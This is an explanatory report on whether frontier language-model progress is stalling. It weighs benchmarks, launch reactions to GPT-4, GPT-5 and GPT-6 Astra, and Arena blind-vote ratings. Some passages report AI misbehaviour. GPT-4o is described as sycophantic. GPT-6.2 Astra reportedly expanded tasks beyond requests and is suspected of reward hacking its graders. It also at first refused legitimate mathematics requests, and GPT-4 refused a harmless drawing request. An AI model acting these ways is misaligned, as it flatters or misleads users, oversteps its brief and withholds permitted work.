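# Is frontier language-model progress approaching a ceiling? Public expectations and the record of model releases

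## What a ceiling would mean, and what else can look like one

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer, by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on them. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available when its developer releases it. Since the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, critics have repeatedly argued that frontier models are close to a limit. Critics made this argument most loudly after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and people still make it. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote that Stanford's long-running study of AI finds that scaling, the practice of improving models by making them and their training bigger, is hitting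 limits.

A ceiling is a level of capability that models approach but do not pass with the methods in use. The definition specifies the methods because they have changed at least once since 2022. A slowdown is only a fall in the rate of gain, and a technology can slow down several times without being near a ceiling.

### How developers build and test the models

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Work on a new model starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could barely follow an instruction, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding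 to a Halt*, a newsletter essay written soon after GPT-5 came out.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the kind of answer that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. This works especially well when a machine can check the answer, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests.

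Reasoning models came out of that kind of training. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it gives its final answer, and every step uses computation. A developer can therefore use more computation to improve answers both during training and each time somebody asks a question. Companies now sell the same model at several effort settings, so a claim about how capable a model is means little unless it specifies the setting. For its published GPT-6.2 Astra results, OpenAI ran its own model at a setting called "xhigh" and Anthropic's at the maximum, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

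Earlier gains came largely from pretraining, the initial stage of training, using bigger models, more data and more computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at answer time. Evidence that pretraining yields less than it used to would therefore not by itself show that models have stopped improving.

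Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they tend to make models look more useful than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and practical usefulness, and calls the models "jagged", meaning that they excel on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. Some sceptics, including Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think the gap is widening. If so, benchmark results could hide a real slowdown, or just as easily suggest one that isn't happening.

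### Four claims in one phrase

"Hitting a wall" can mean that capability has stopped rising, that it is rising more slowly, that each extra unit of computation adds less capability, or that ordinary users have stopped noticing the gains. People tend to treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

The slide from computation to speed is the easiest to correct, because the relation between the two is simple. Write C for capability, K for the computation that developers use, and t for time. Then

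dC/dt = (dC/dK) × (dK/dt)

The rate of progress is the capability gained from each added unit of computation, multiplied by how fast developers add computation. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation raises capability by one fixed step, and that developers manage a tenfold increase every two years. Capability then rises at a steady pace, even though each added unit of computation contributes only a tenth of what it did two years earlier. (The scaling laws that researchers fitted to pretraining, which link computation to prediction error, have diminishing returns built into them.) Conversely, if each added unit contributes as much as before but developers add computation half as fast, progress is half as fast, even though returns have not fallen.

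If capability has plateaued, its growth must have slowed at some point. But a plateau wouldn't necessarily mean that returns to computation had diminished. Capability would also stop rising if companies ran out of money for chips or governments banned larger training runs, even if each unit of computation were as productive as before. Users might not notice a plateau, because products can improve for years on top of an unchanged model as developers add web search or voice and cut prices. Serious people plan for a plateau. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

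What users notice is the loosest of the four. *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), an opinion piece in The National, argues that most firms are far from using all the capabilities they already have. Such a firm would notice little difference with even a much better model. Users can also dislike a release for reasons other than a lack of capability. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reported mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra but rated its intelligence very high. He complained that it was bad at working out what the user wanted.

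Whether progress has slowed also depends on the scale used to measure it, because capability has no natural unit. If a model can complete one-hour tasks and its successors, released a year apart, can complete tasks of two, four and eight hours, progress is accelerating in hours but constant in doublings. On a test where the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 10% to 5%, the gain in points halves each time, even though each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, takes the logarithm of task length before fitting any trend, so "steady progress" there means steady doubling. That choice is sensible, but other scales are possible, so anyone who says that progress has slowed should be able to state which scale they are using.

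### The releases in question

The table lists the releases that most of the argument depends on. Most are from OpenAI because most of the public controversy has been about its numbered models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | Poor at following instructions |
| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | The public's first wide contact with the technology |
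| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Accepted images as well as text |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | A larger pretrained model, not a reasoning model |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Second-generation reasoning model, announced in December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Offered quick answers and longer reasoning under one name |
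| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | For selected organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | A "generational leap", in the words of OpenAI's president |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Cheaper per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November 2026 | Newer than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls its most powerful model |

The date and description of GPT-6 Astra come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) confirms the month of Gemini 4's release, and *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up by the technology blog TecAdmin, gives the day. The round-up also dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November and Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, so three companies released new flagships within ten days.

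### Six explanations for a disappointing release

A new model could disappoint much of its audience for at least six reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

Growth in capability may really have slowed. If so, yearly gains should shrink on every measure that still has room to show them, including old and new tests, tasks that developers never trained for, and paid work. Gains should also shrink in the models that companies use internally before release. Forecasts that extend the earlier trend should turn out too high. One flat line on a chart is weak evidence of a slowdown, since each of the other five mechanisms can also produce one.

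Sometimes the test has run out of headroom. A model that answers 45 questions out of 100 can have a successor that gains 40 points; a model that answers 90 cannot, and a perfect successor would add only ten. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. Obsolete makes the point about comparisons between GPT-5 and GPT-4: on tests that GPT-4 had nearly maxed out, another leap like the one from GPT-3 was arithmetically impossible. What gives saturation away is where the flattening happens. It should set in at about the same score for every developer, whatever the date, while harder tests taken by the same models go on showing large gains. A slowdown in capability should instead show up at about the same date on tests of very different difficulty. (A test that is far too hard also produces a flat line, at the bottom, and progress on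 it then seems to come from nowhere.)

The people judging AI models may have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) develops this idea using a theory from psychology that people judge things against a reference level formed by their past experience. As AI models in general improve, the reference level rises, and an answer that pleased people a year ago now disappoints them. The paper represents each judge as having a threshold of acceptable quality. A judge who is shown two answers rejects both if neither reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one.

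The rising-standard account leads to fairly specific predictions about frozen models, which are versions that do not change. People should reject both models in the same frozen pair more often over time. Their ranking of the two should hold steady, because choosing the better of two answers side by side requires no remembered standard. If one of the models had secretly got worse, the ranking would change. If judges had merely become careless, the stronger model's share of the wins would drift towards half. If the crowd had changed, with sceptics replacing enthusiasts, each person's verdicts should stay the same, whereas on the rising-standard account each person becomes harsher. Ordinary complaints about a chatbot are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, partly because companies do alter models without changing the product name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that compared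 two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences in behaviour.

More frequent releases make each step smaller even when the pace of progress is constant. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, while GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At a steady pace, the second step should be about a fourteenth the size of the first, so anyone who expects every release to feel like GPT-4 will be repeatedly disappointed. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, counts twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year.

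The early releases also set a misleading standard. As Obsolete recounts, ChatGPT was a refinement of technology almost a year old, and OpenAI already had a far more capable model when ChatGPT launched. Less than four months later, it released GPT-4. People who first met the technology through ChatGPT saw a long stretch of progress arrive in one winter. Now rivals release models almost monthly, and people usually compare a new release with a competitor's model from a few weeks before. If frequent releases explain the apparent slowdown, gains should look small from one release to the next but undiminished from one year to the next. Epoch AI warns that frequent releases can also, by themselves, make progress look faster in a trend analysis, so its analysts also ran their tests on values interpolated for every day between record-setting models.

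Progress can also seem to stall when models improve mainly at tasks most people don't give them. Chatbots have written good recipes and polite emails for some time, so someone who uses them only for that won't notice when a new model is better at other things. Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, where machines can check answers. If this explanation is right, gains should be large in checkable fields and small elsewhere, and new releases should impress specialists more than everyone else. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of its own business customers, loosely fits this pattern. Staff in technical roles used the frontier models more than staff in administration or sales. Departments whose type of work had gained more on a benchmark of professional tasks also shifted more of their requests to those models,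 but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, so other factors matter too.

This explanation is less encouraging for optimists than it first seems. If models are improving quickly in mathematics but slowly in everything a machine cannot grade, then people who say progress has slowed may be right about most of what they do.

Finally, the launch may have been faulty, or the company may have kept its strongest model back. According to Obsolete, GPT-5 arrived with technical bugs and confusion about which model was answering. If a bad launch is to blame, opinion should recover once the company repairs the product, even without new training. If the company is withholding a stronger model, outside testers with access to it should see better results than the public product gives, and the next general release should improve more than its date alone would suggest. Companies do withhold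 models. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But outsiders can seldom check what a company has in reserve, so anyone who wants to believe that progress is fine can easily turn to this explanation.

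Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Unlike holding back a finished model, which hides progress that has already happened, starting a training run late postpones the progress itself. If other companies did the same and yearly gains then shrank, the slowdown would be real but would not be evidence of a ceiling.

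## What was promised, and how GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 were received

How people react to a model depends partly on what they expected, so a record of each model's reception has to start with what its maker had told them. OpenAI lowered expectations for GPT-4 before its launch and raised them for GPT-5, so GPT-4 would probably have been received more warmly even if the two models had been equally large steps forward.

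### GPT-4: a guarded launch and a large surprise

In the winter before GPT-4 came out, people shared a picture that showed GPT-3 as a dot and GPT-4 as an enormous circle with 100 trillion weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the figure in an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023 and said that people were "begging to be disappointed". On launch day he wrote that the model was still flawed and limited, and that it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation, and said that the gain was in harder tasks. People best remembered the simulated bar exam, on which OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth.

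Companies adopted GPT-4 at once. The journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, lists Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley among the organisations that built it into their products. Lovely thinks GPT-4 may have mattered more to insiders than ChatGPT had, because GPT-3.5 was useful as a proof of concept and for little else. The public warnings that followed also suggest that people were not disappointed in the model. Soon after its release, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in frontier research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, began to warn in public that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival.

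Gary Marcus, one of the doubters, wrote that GPT-4 was both amazing and a failure, because it still made things up and nobody could rely on it. Such doubts did little to reduce the enthusiasm that spring.

GPT-4's reputation has since fallen sharply. Lovely wrote in August 2025 that it would be "dead on arrival" if it were released then. The AI commentator Peter Gostev, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *GPT-5*, went back to the oldest version he could get, from June 2023, and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. It refused to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and none of the code it wrote for him worked. This was one person's informal trial, but it suggests that people remembered GPT-4 as better than it was, and that many of those who compared GPT-5 with it were relying on that memory.

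### GPT-4.5: a shrug

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman wrote that it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but he warned that it was giant and expensive and would not "crush benchmarks". Developers paid thirty times as much for input text as they did with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from May 2024.

The reaction to GPT-4.5 was muted. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted five pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and asked his followers to vote. They preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July. A few weeks later, though, a user unhappy with GPT-5 told Altman that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had excelled at creative writing.

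### GPT-5: the promise and the launch

Altman had raised expectations much higher for GPT-5. In February 2025, according to the technology site Futurism, he said that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also said that the new model had scared him, and that talking to it would be like talking to an expert with a doctorate, whereas GPT-4 was like talking to a student. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, without explanation, and many people took it as a boast.

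OpenAI had built GPT-5 for the mass market. *GPT-5 Users Say It Seriously Sucks* reports that Altman said on launch day the company had mainly pushed for usefulness and a low price. He later explained that OpenAI was short of chips, and that it could have made another giant model but would then have had to disappoint most of the people who wanted to use it. The shortage was a good reason to build a cheaper model, but such a model is hard to reconcile with a picture of the Death Star.

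Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's paying subscribers picked a model from a menu. GPT-5 largely replaced the menu with a router, software that decides for each question whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The day after launch, Altman told users on Reddit that the router had been out of action for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. A user who asked a hard question could get the fast model's answer under the name GPT-5, and nothing on the screen showed which model had answered.

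*AI plateau?* (2025), from the Israeli technology news site CTech, describes two GPT-5 errors that spread widely after people posted them. GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry", and when a user showed it a picture of a zebra with five legs, it replied that the fifth was an optical illusion. A product that OpenAI had advertised as an expert with a doctorate should not make these errors. But people could not tell from a screenshot whether the reasoning model or another model had answered.

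The angriest complaints had little to do with intelligence. OpenAI had removed all its older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Tangermann collected the first day's posts from Reddit, where users objected to short replies, limits they reached within an hour, and a tone one of them compared to an overworked secretary's. Several suspected the release was a way to save money. Thousands signed a petition for GPT-4o's return. Altman relented within a day, according to *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, while CTech dates the model's return for paying subscribers to the following Tuesday. OpenAI then announced that it was also making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier.

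GPT-4o was well known for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. OpenAI could learn something about its product from the users who wanted the flattering model back, but their demand isn't evidence about the limits of machine learning. Mowshowitz rightly asked what any of this had to do with a wall.

More informed critics focused on GPT-5's performance rather than its personality, and their points deserve more weight. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told reporters that the improvements were much more marginal than he had expected. The AI researcher Eli Lifland noticed that, in OpenAI's own results, GPT-5 had improved on only one family of coding tests. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton found that other models mostly outperformed GPT-5 in his team's evaluations, though it was very cheap. One benchmark cost $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Anthropic's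 Opus 4.1, which was more accurate. The developer Kieran Klaassen said GPT-5 was very good but like something from a year earlier.

Marcus was the harshest critic. He called GPT-5 disappointing and its launch chaotic, and wrote that people "had grown to expect miracles" and had received one more incremental advance. He also told the *Financial Times* that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the attempt to use scaling to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and that it had not worked.

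That inference depends on GPT-5 having been a serious test of scaling. Marcus would have had a strong case if OpenAI had trained the biggest model it could and gained little from it. But Altman said the company chose a model it could afford to serve, which would make GPT-5 a poor test. He had an obvious interest in saying so, though the price supports his account, since companies don't usually sell their largest model at a fraction of what competitors charge.

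Much of the press followed Marcus at least part of the way. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the *New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this, and the *Financial Times* asked whether it was hitting a wall. CTech wrote that GPT-5 was perhaps not even a noticeable improvement on the generation before. (The same article gives GPT-4o's age as more than two years. It was fifteen months old, so the writer seems to have run it together with GPT-4, and a reader would come away with an exaggerated idea of how long OpenAI had stood still.)

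Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong and that the leading models were clustering around similar performance. Lovely thinks the impression that GPT-5 had failed affected policy, and he points to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz shared the worry, but he thought the officials concerned had settled on their course months earlier and used GPT-5 as a convenient argument for it.

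GPT-5 also received praise, although it was quieter. The software engineer Simon Willison wrote that the model was no dramatic departure but rarely made mistakes on the things he used models for. Even *GPT-5 failed the hype test* singled out coding as something the model did well. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the release, and Mowshowitz reported that usage was well up. A cheap model will attract usage whether or not it is a breakthrough, so these figures mainly show that customers weren't leaving in large numbers, despite the complaints on Reddit.

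### Whether o1 and o3 had already delivered the leap

Lovely and Mowshowitz both replied to the coverage within weeks. Their central argument was that OpenAI had released GPT-4o and then the reasoning models o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that each release had included part of the improvement. By August 2025, people who followed the field closely were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was four months old. If OpenAI hadn't released the intermediate models, they would have been comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.

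Lovely adds that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which would have seemed to deserve it more. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the model beat the previous best scores on some of the hardest tests of mathematics, programming and science by double-digit margins. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Gostev accepted that GPT-5 was a fairly iterative step from o3, but he called it absurd to claim that two years had brought no progress.

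The argument that earlier releases made GPT-5's improvement seem smaller has some merit, but its supporters tend to overlook that most ChatGPT users had never used o1 or o3. Altman said in August 2025 that, before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and about 7% of ordinary subscribers had used a reasoning model on a given day. On the simplest version of the argument, people who had skipped the earlier reasoning models should have been astonished by GPT-5, because they saw the whole improvement at once.

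The most likely explanation is that most of them still weren't using the reasoning model. After the launch, Altman said that 7% of free users and 24% of subscribers were using it, a large increase that still left most people with only quick answers. So they were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5's fast model, and the two were similar. Mowshowitz similarly complains that people judged GPT-5 when they should have judged GPT-5-Thinking. He credits Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, with the more general point that progress looks slow to people who follow the fast, free models, faster to those who follow the reasoning models, and fastest to those who follow the expensive versions that use the most computation on each answer.

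The *Financial Times* used Altman's remark that chatbots like ChatGPT "are not going to get much better" as evidence that progress was hitting a wall. But Altman had also said that the models were still improving rapidly. Mowshowitz thinks he meant that casual conversation leaves little room for improvement, which seems right.

Whether Altman kept his February promise depends on how one reads it. When he made the comparison, o1 was already on sale and OpenAI had already announced o3, so he could have meant the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, including everything released on the way. Lovely thinks he was roughly right on that reading, though there may have been some relative slowdown. The combined indices later in this report give figures on this. But most people thought he was promising how much would change for them on launch day, and on that reading the promise plainly failed. Mowshowitz,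 though impatient with the critics, agreed that OpenAI had overhyped the release and that the direct step from o3 and GPT-4o was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The argument could also excuse almost any disappointing release, because defenders can say that the previous release had already delivered the gain, even during a genuine slowdown. A large total gain over a long period would rule out such a slowdown, but nobody can measure that from the reactions to a single launch.

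Repairing the router and bringing back GPT-4o doesn't seem to have won over the people who post about ChatGPT. When GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025, TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* quoted a user who called it everything they hated about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, "but worse". Users again complained that it was boring and robotic. They seem to have disliked something OpenAI had chosen, rather than a fault in the router.

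### GPT-6 Astra: a warmer welcome

OpenAI's claims for the next numbered generation were no more modest. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of 3 September 2026, presents the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world ("aligned" here means roughly that it does what its users intend). According to Axios, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI had trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, so this time the company could not be said to have economised on training.

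Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores are a large advance, but they don't fit that definition well.

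The first reactions were nevertheless much better than GPT-5's had been. *GPT-6 Astra*, published in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported 36 million views and 164,000 likes within nine hours and judged the launch OpenAI's most successful since that of the video model Sora. The newsletter had early access to Astra and had run more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through it. It described Astra as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right", able to train other models, label data and repair whole systems.

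In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) wrote that he had switched back from Anthropic's Claude to GPT-6 Astra for nearly everything except design and the most ambitious projects. He found it better at handling ambiguity and working out what he meant, but slower than he wanted. He had to revise the review almost immediately because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 after he had written it, whereas GPT-4 had faced no comparable competitor.

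Willison (2026) ran his usual small test, asking a model to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. He found Astra's pelicans much better than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6, whose best attempt still looked like a collection of abstract shapes. The 2023 version of GPT-4 had refused the same request from Gostev.

Marcus's response was perhaps the most telling, because he had spent four years arguing that the field was near a wall. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model pretty impressive and said that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He disputed that it was AGI, expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and called his assessment very tentative. He also had his own reason to be pleased, since Astra appeared to build explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had long recommended.

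Other reviewers liked parts of GPT-6 Astra. Parrott, who writes for Every, a media and software company that tests new models on its own work, reported that the team would use Astra for writing, consulting and visual prototypes but keep Fable 5.1 for complicated products. Creator Economy's writer had planned to move all his ChatGPT work to Astra but changed his mind because it kept ignoring parts of his written instructions for producing a podcast, which older models had followed, even after he simplified them. The Algorithmic Bridge called Astra great but argued that it would change people's lives only as fast as they could absorb its output. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* treated the grander language as marketing, noting that Fable 5.1 still led a widely used combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

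Astra was better received than GPT-5, so rising public standards can't be the whole explanation for a bad launch. Astra's advantage over competitors was short-lived, though. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

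### GPT-6.2 Astra: higher scores, unhappier users

OpenAI's claims for the successor were narrower and more practical. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a model for "your hardest projects" that costs much less per task. It says that the model's documents and slides read less like AI work and that its writing has less filler, and it calls the model the best in the world for scientists. On launch day, Altman wrote that the new models were very smart but acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making them nice to work with.

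Users agreed with him about that. Ten days later, Mowshowitz gathered mostly negative feedback in thezvi and concluded that the model had very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". Astra misread what users wanted and tended to expand tasks beyond what anyone had asked for. Mowshowitz suspected that training was the cause, because the model seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what a person wanted. When a model earns its reward in a way that its designers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

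Every was blunter, writing that "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2" and that nobody who tried it had switched back to it. The team found that it stopped too early on large coding jobs and called it a real step back for writing, which OpenAI said it had improved. Every's verdict is more informative than most because the company had tried GPT-6 Astra on its own work in September and recommended it for writing, so a different set of reviewers can't explain the change of mind.

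The favourable reactions came largely from people with very hard problems. One user said that the model had finished a mathematics project after two months of work on it with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Another said that it made quick progress on logic-heavy problems where Fable had been slower. A third found it basically unusable for mathematics at first because it refused his requests, but after an update fixed this, he found it an improved version of the original Astra. Several people had another company's model give Astra closely defined tasks and check the results, so that they could use Astra's intelligence without having to talk to it.

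Some ordinary consumers were receptive. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a reviewer and mother of three asked for a website to organise her family's calendar, meals and chores, and in about 15 minutes got one that she said she would use. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* found both jokes and cautious interest in the first public comments. One user compared the model's presentation to a 1990 introduction to Excel, and another promised to try it. Both seem to have been reacting to the announcement, since neither mentioned using the model.

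### Who comments, and what their comments can measure

Most people who review a model on its first day were given early access by the company. Marcus complained in September that enthusiasts had an early look at Astra and sceptics did not, and he expected the enthusiasm to cool as it had before. Users of OpenAI's own forum had noticed the same thing. When one asked in the announcement thread, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, how to get early access, another suggested having at least 100,000 followers.

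In the following days, reactions turn more negative. A day after the release of GPT-5.2, the Croatian technology magazine Bug's *ChatGPT 5.2 je stigao, no korisnici tvrde* described social networks already full of complaints, but remarked that dissatisfied users are always louder than the majority of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, who may have found the model fine. TechRadar doubted that the complainers had used it enough to justify so strong a reaction. Even ten thousand signatures on the petition to restore GPT-4o would amount to one for every 80,000 weekly users. Nobody asked the others, who may have been content or may not have noticed any change.

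Heavy users are overrepresented at every stage. They had learned the strengths of each model on the old menu, so they lost the most when the GPT-5 release removed it, and they are also the people who run into usage limits. Programmers, mathematicians and professional writers post a great deal about these models, while casual users mostly don't. The best-known commentators also had public positions to defend. Marcus had predicted a wall. Lovely and Mowshowitz believe that fast progress is dangerous and wanted governments to keep taking it seriously, and Sacks wanted the opposite. These interests help explain why the most vocal people rarely said that a release was about what they had expected, though having such interests doesn't make anyone's arguments wrong.

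Reactions are still good evidence on some matters. Within hours, they showed that GPT-5's router was broken and that OpenAI had misjudged how attached people were to GPT-4o. They can also show whether people trust a model with their work, which test scores can't. The podcast producer, for example, went back to older models because Astra ignored his rules. If Mowshowitz is right that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to score well with automatic graders, users may have noticed a weakness that some of the tests could not detect.

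Showing that progress has slowed requires comparing the latest gain with earlier gains on one scale, but launch reactions use a different comparison each time. People judged GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, GPT-5 against o3 and an inflated memory of GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra against a competitor released days earlier. Reception can also worsen while measured performance improves. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of roughly five points in 75 days. People nevertheless liked GPT-6.2 Astra less.

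## Blind votes by users

Reactions at launch depend on a model's name, its price and what its maker promised. A vote between two unlabelled answers removes most of those influences. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena that has collected votes since spring 2023, a visitor types any request and sees two answers side by side, from models the site picks. The visitor votes for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Gostev (2026), who works for Arena, counted more than 5.5 million votes on text answers in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about the site's data.

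### How votes become ratings

Arena fits what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The method gives each AI model one number for its strength and adjusts all the numbers together until they predict the recorded wins and losses as closely as possible. Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and the method can compare two models that never met if they faced some of the same opponents. Arena reports the numbers on the Elo scale used in chess. If one model's rating is D points above another's, its expected score against that opponent is

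E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth one point and a tie worth half. Take a gap of 245 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.61, ten to the power of −0.61 is about 0.24, and 1/1.24 is about 0.80, so the stronger model should win about 80% of the time. A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, while a 25-point gap means that the stronger model wins less than 54% of the time.

Only the gaps between Elo ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Obegi (2026), who runs an AI hedge fund, wrote that intelligence as measured by Elo had risen by roughly 18% between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and contrasted that with a 160-fold increase in the length of tasks that models could handle. He got the 18% by dividing a gain of 231 points by GPT-4's rating of 1,274, which depends on where Arena started its scale. A 231-point gap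 means that the newer model should win about 79% of its votes against GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, contains the same mistake, putting the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The gap was 39 points, which means the American model should win about 56% of the votes between them.

Ratings also don't show whether either answer was good, since a model can win with a bad answer if its opponent's is worse. Users can record that neither answer was good by choosing the fourth button.

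### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

Chen and colleagues used the "both are bad" votes to test their idea that people's standards rise as AI improves. They took Arena's public log from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only the votes that compared two frozen models. A model counted as frozen if it was a dated version that its company says it will not alter, or if anyone can download its weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

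Simply plotting the share of rejections over time would have misled them, because the site keeps changing which models it shows. Suppose that voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair and 10% of the time for a strong one. If Arena shows more strong pairs each month, rejections fall even though nobody has changed their mind about anything. So the researchers used fixed effects, which give every pair its own baseline:

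R = a(pair) + b × months + error

R is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. The baseline a(pair) accounts for everything constant about the two models, including how good they are. The slope b measures the monthly increase in how often voters reject both answers from the same two models.

The rejection rate rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Its average was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years without a regression. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, although the later votes came only about five months after the earlier ones on average.

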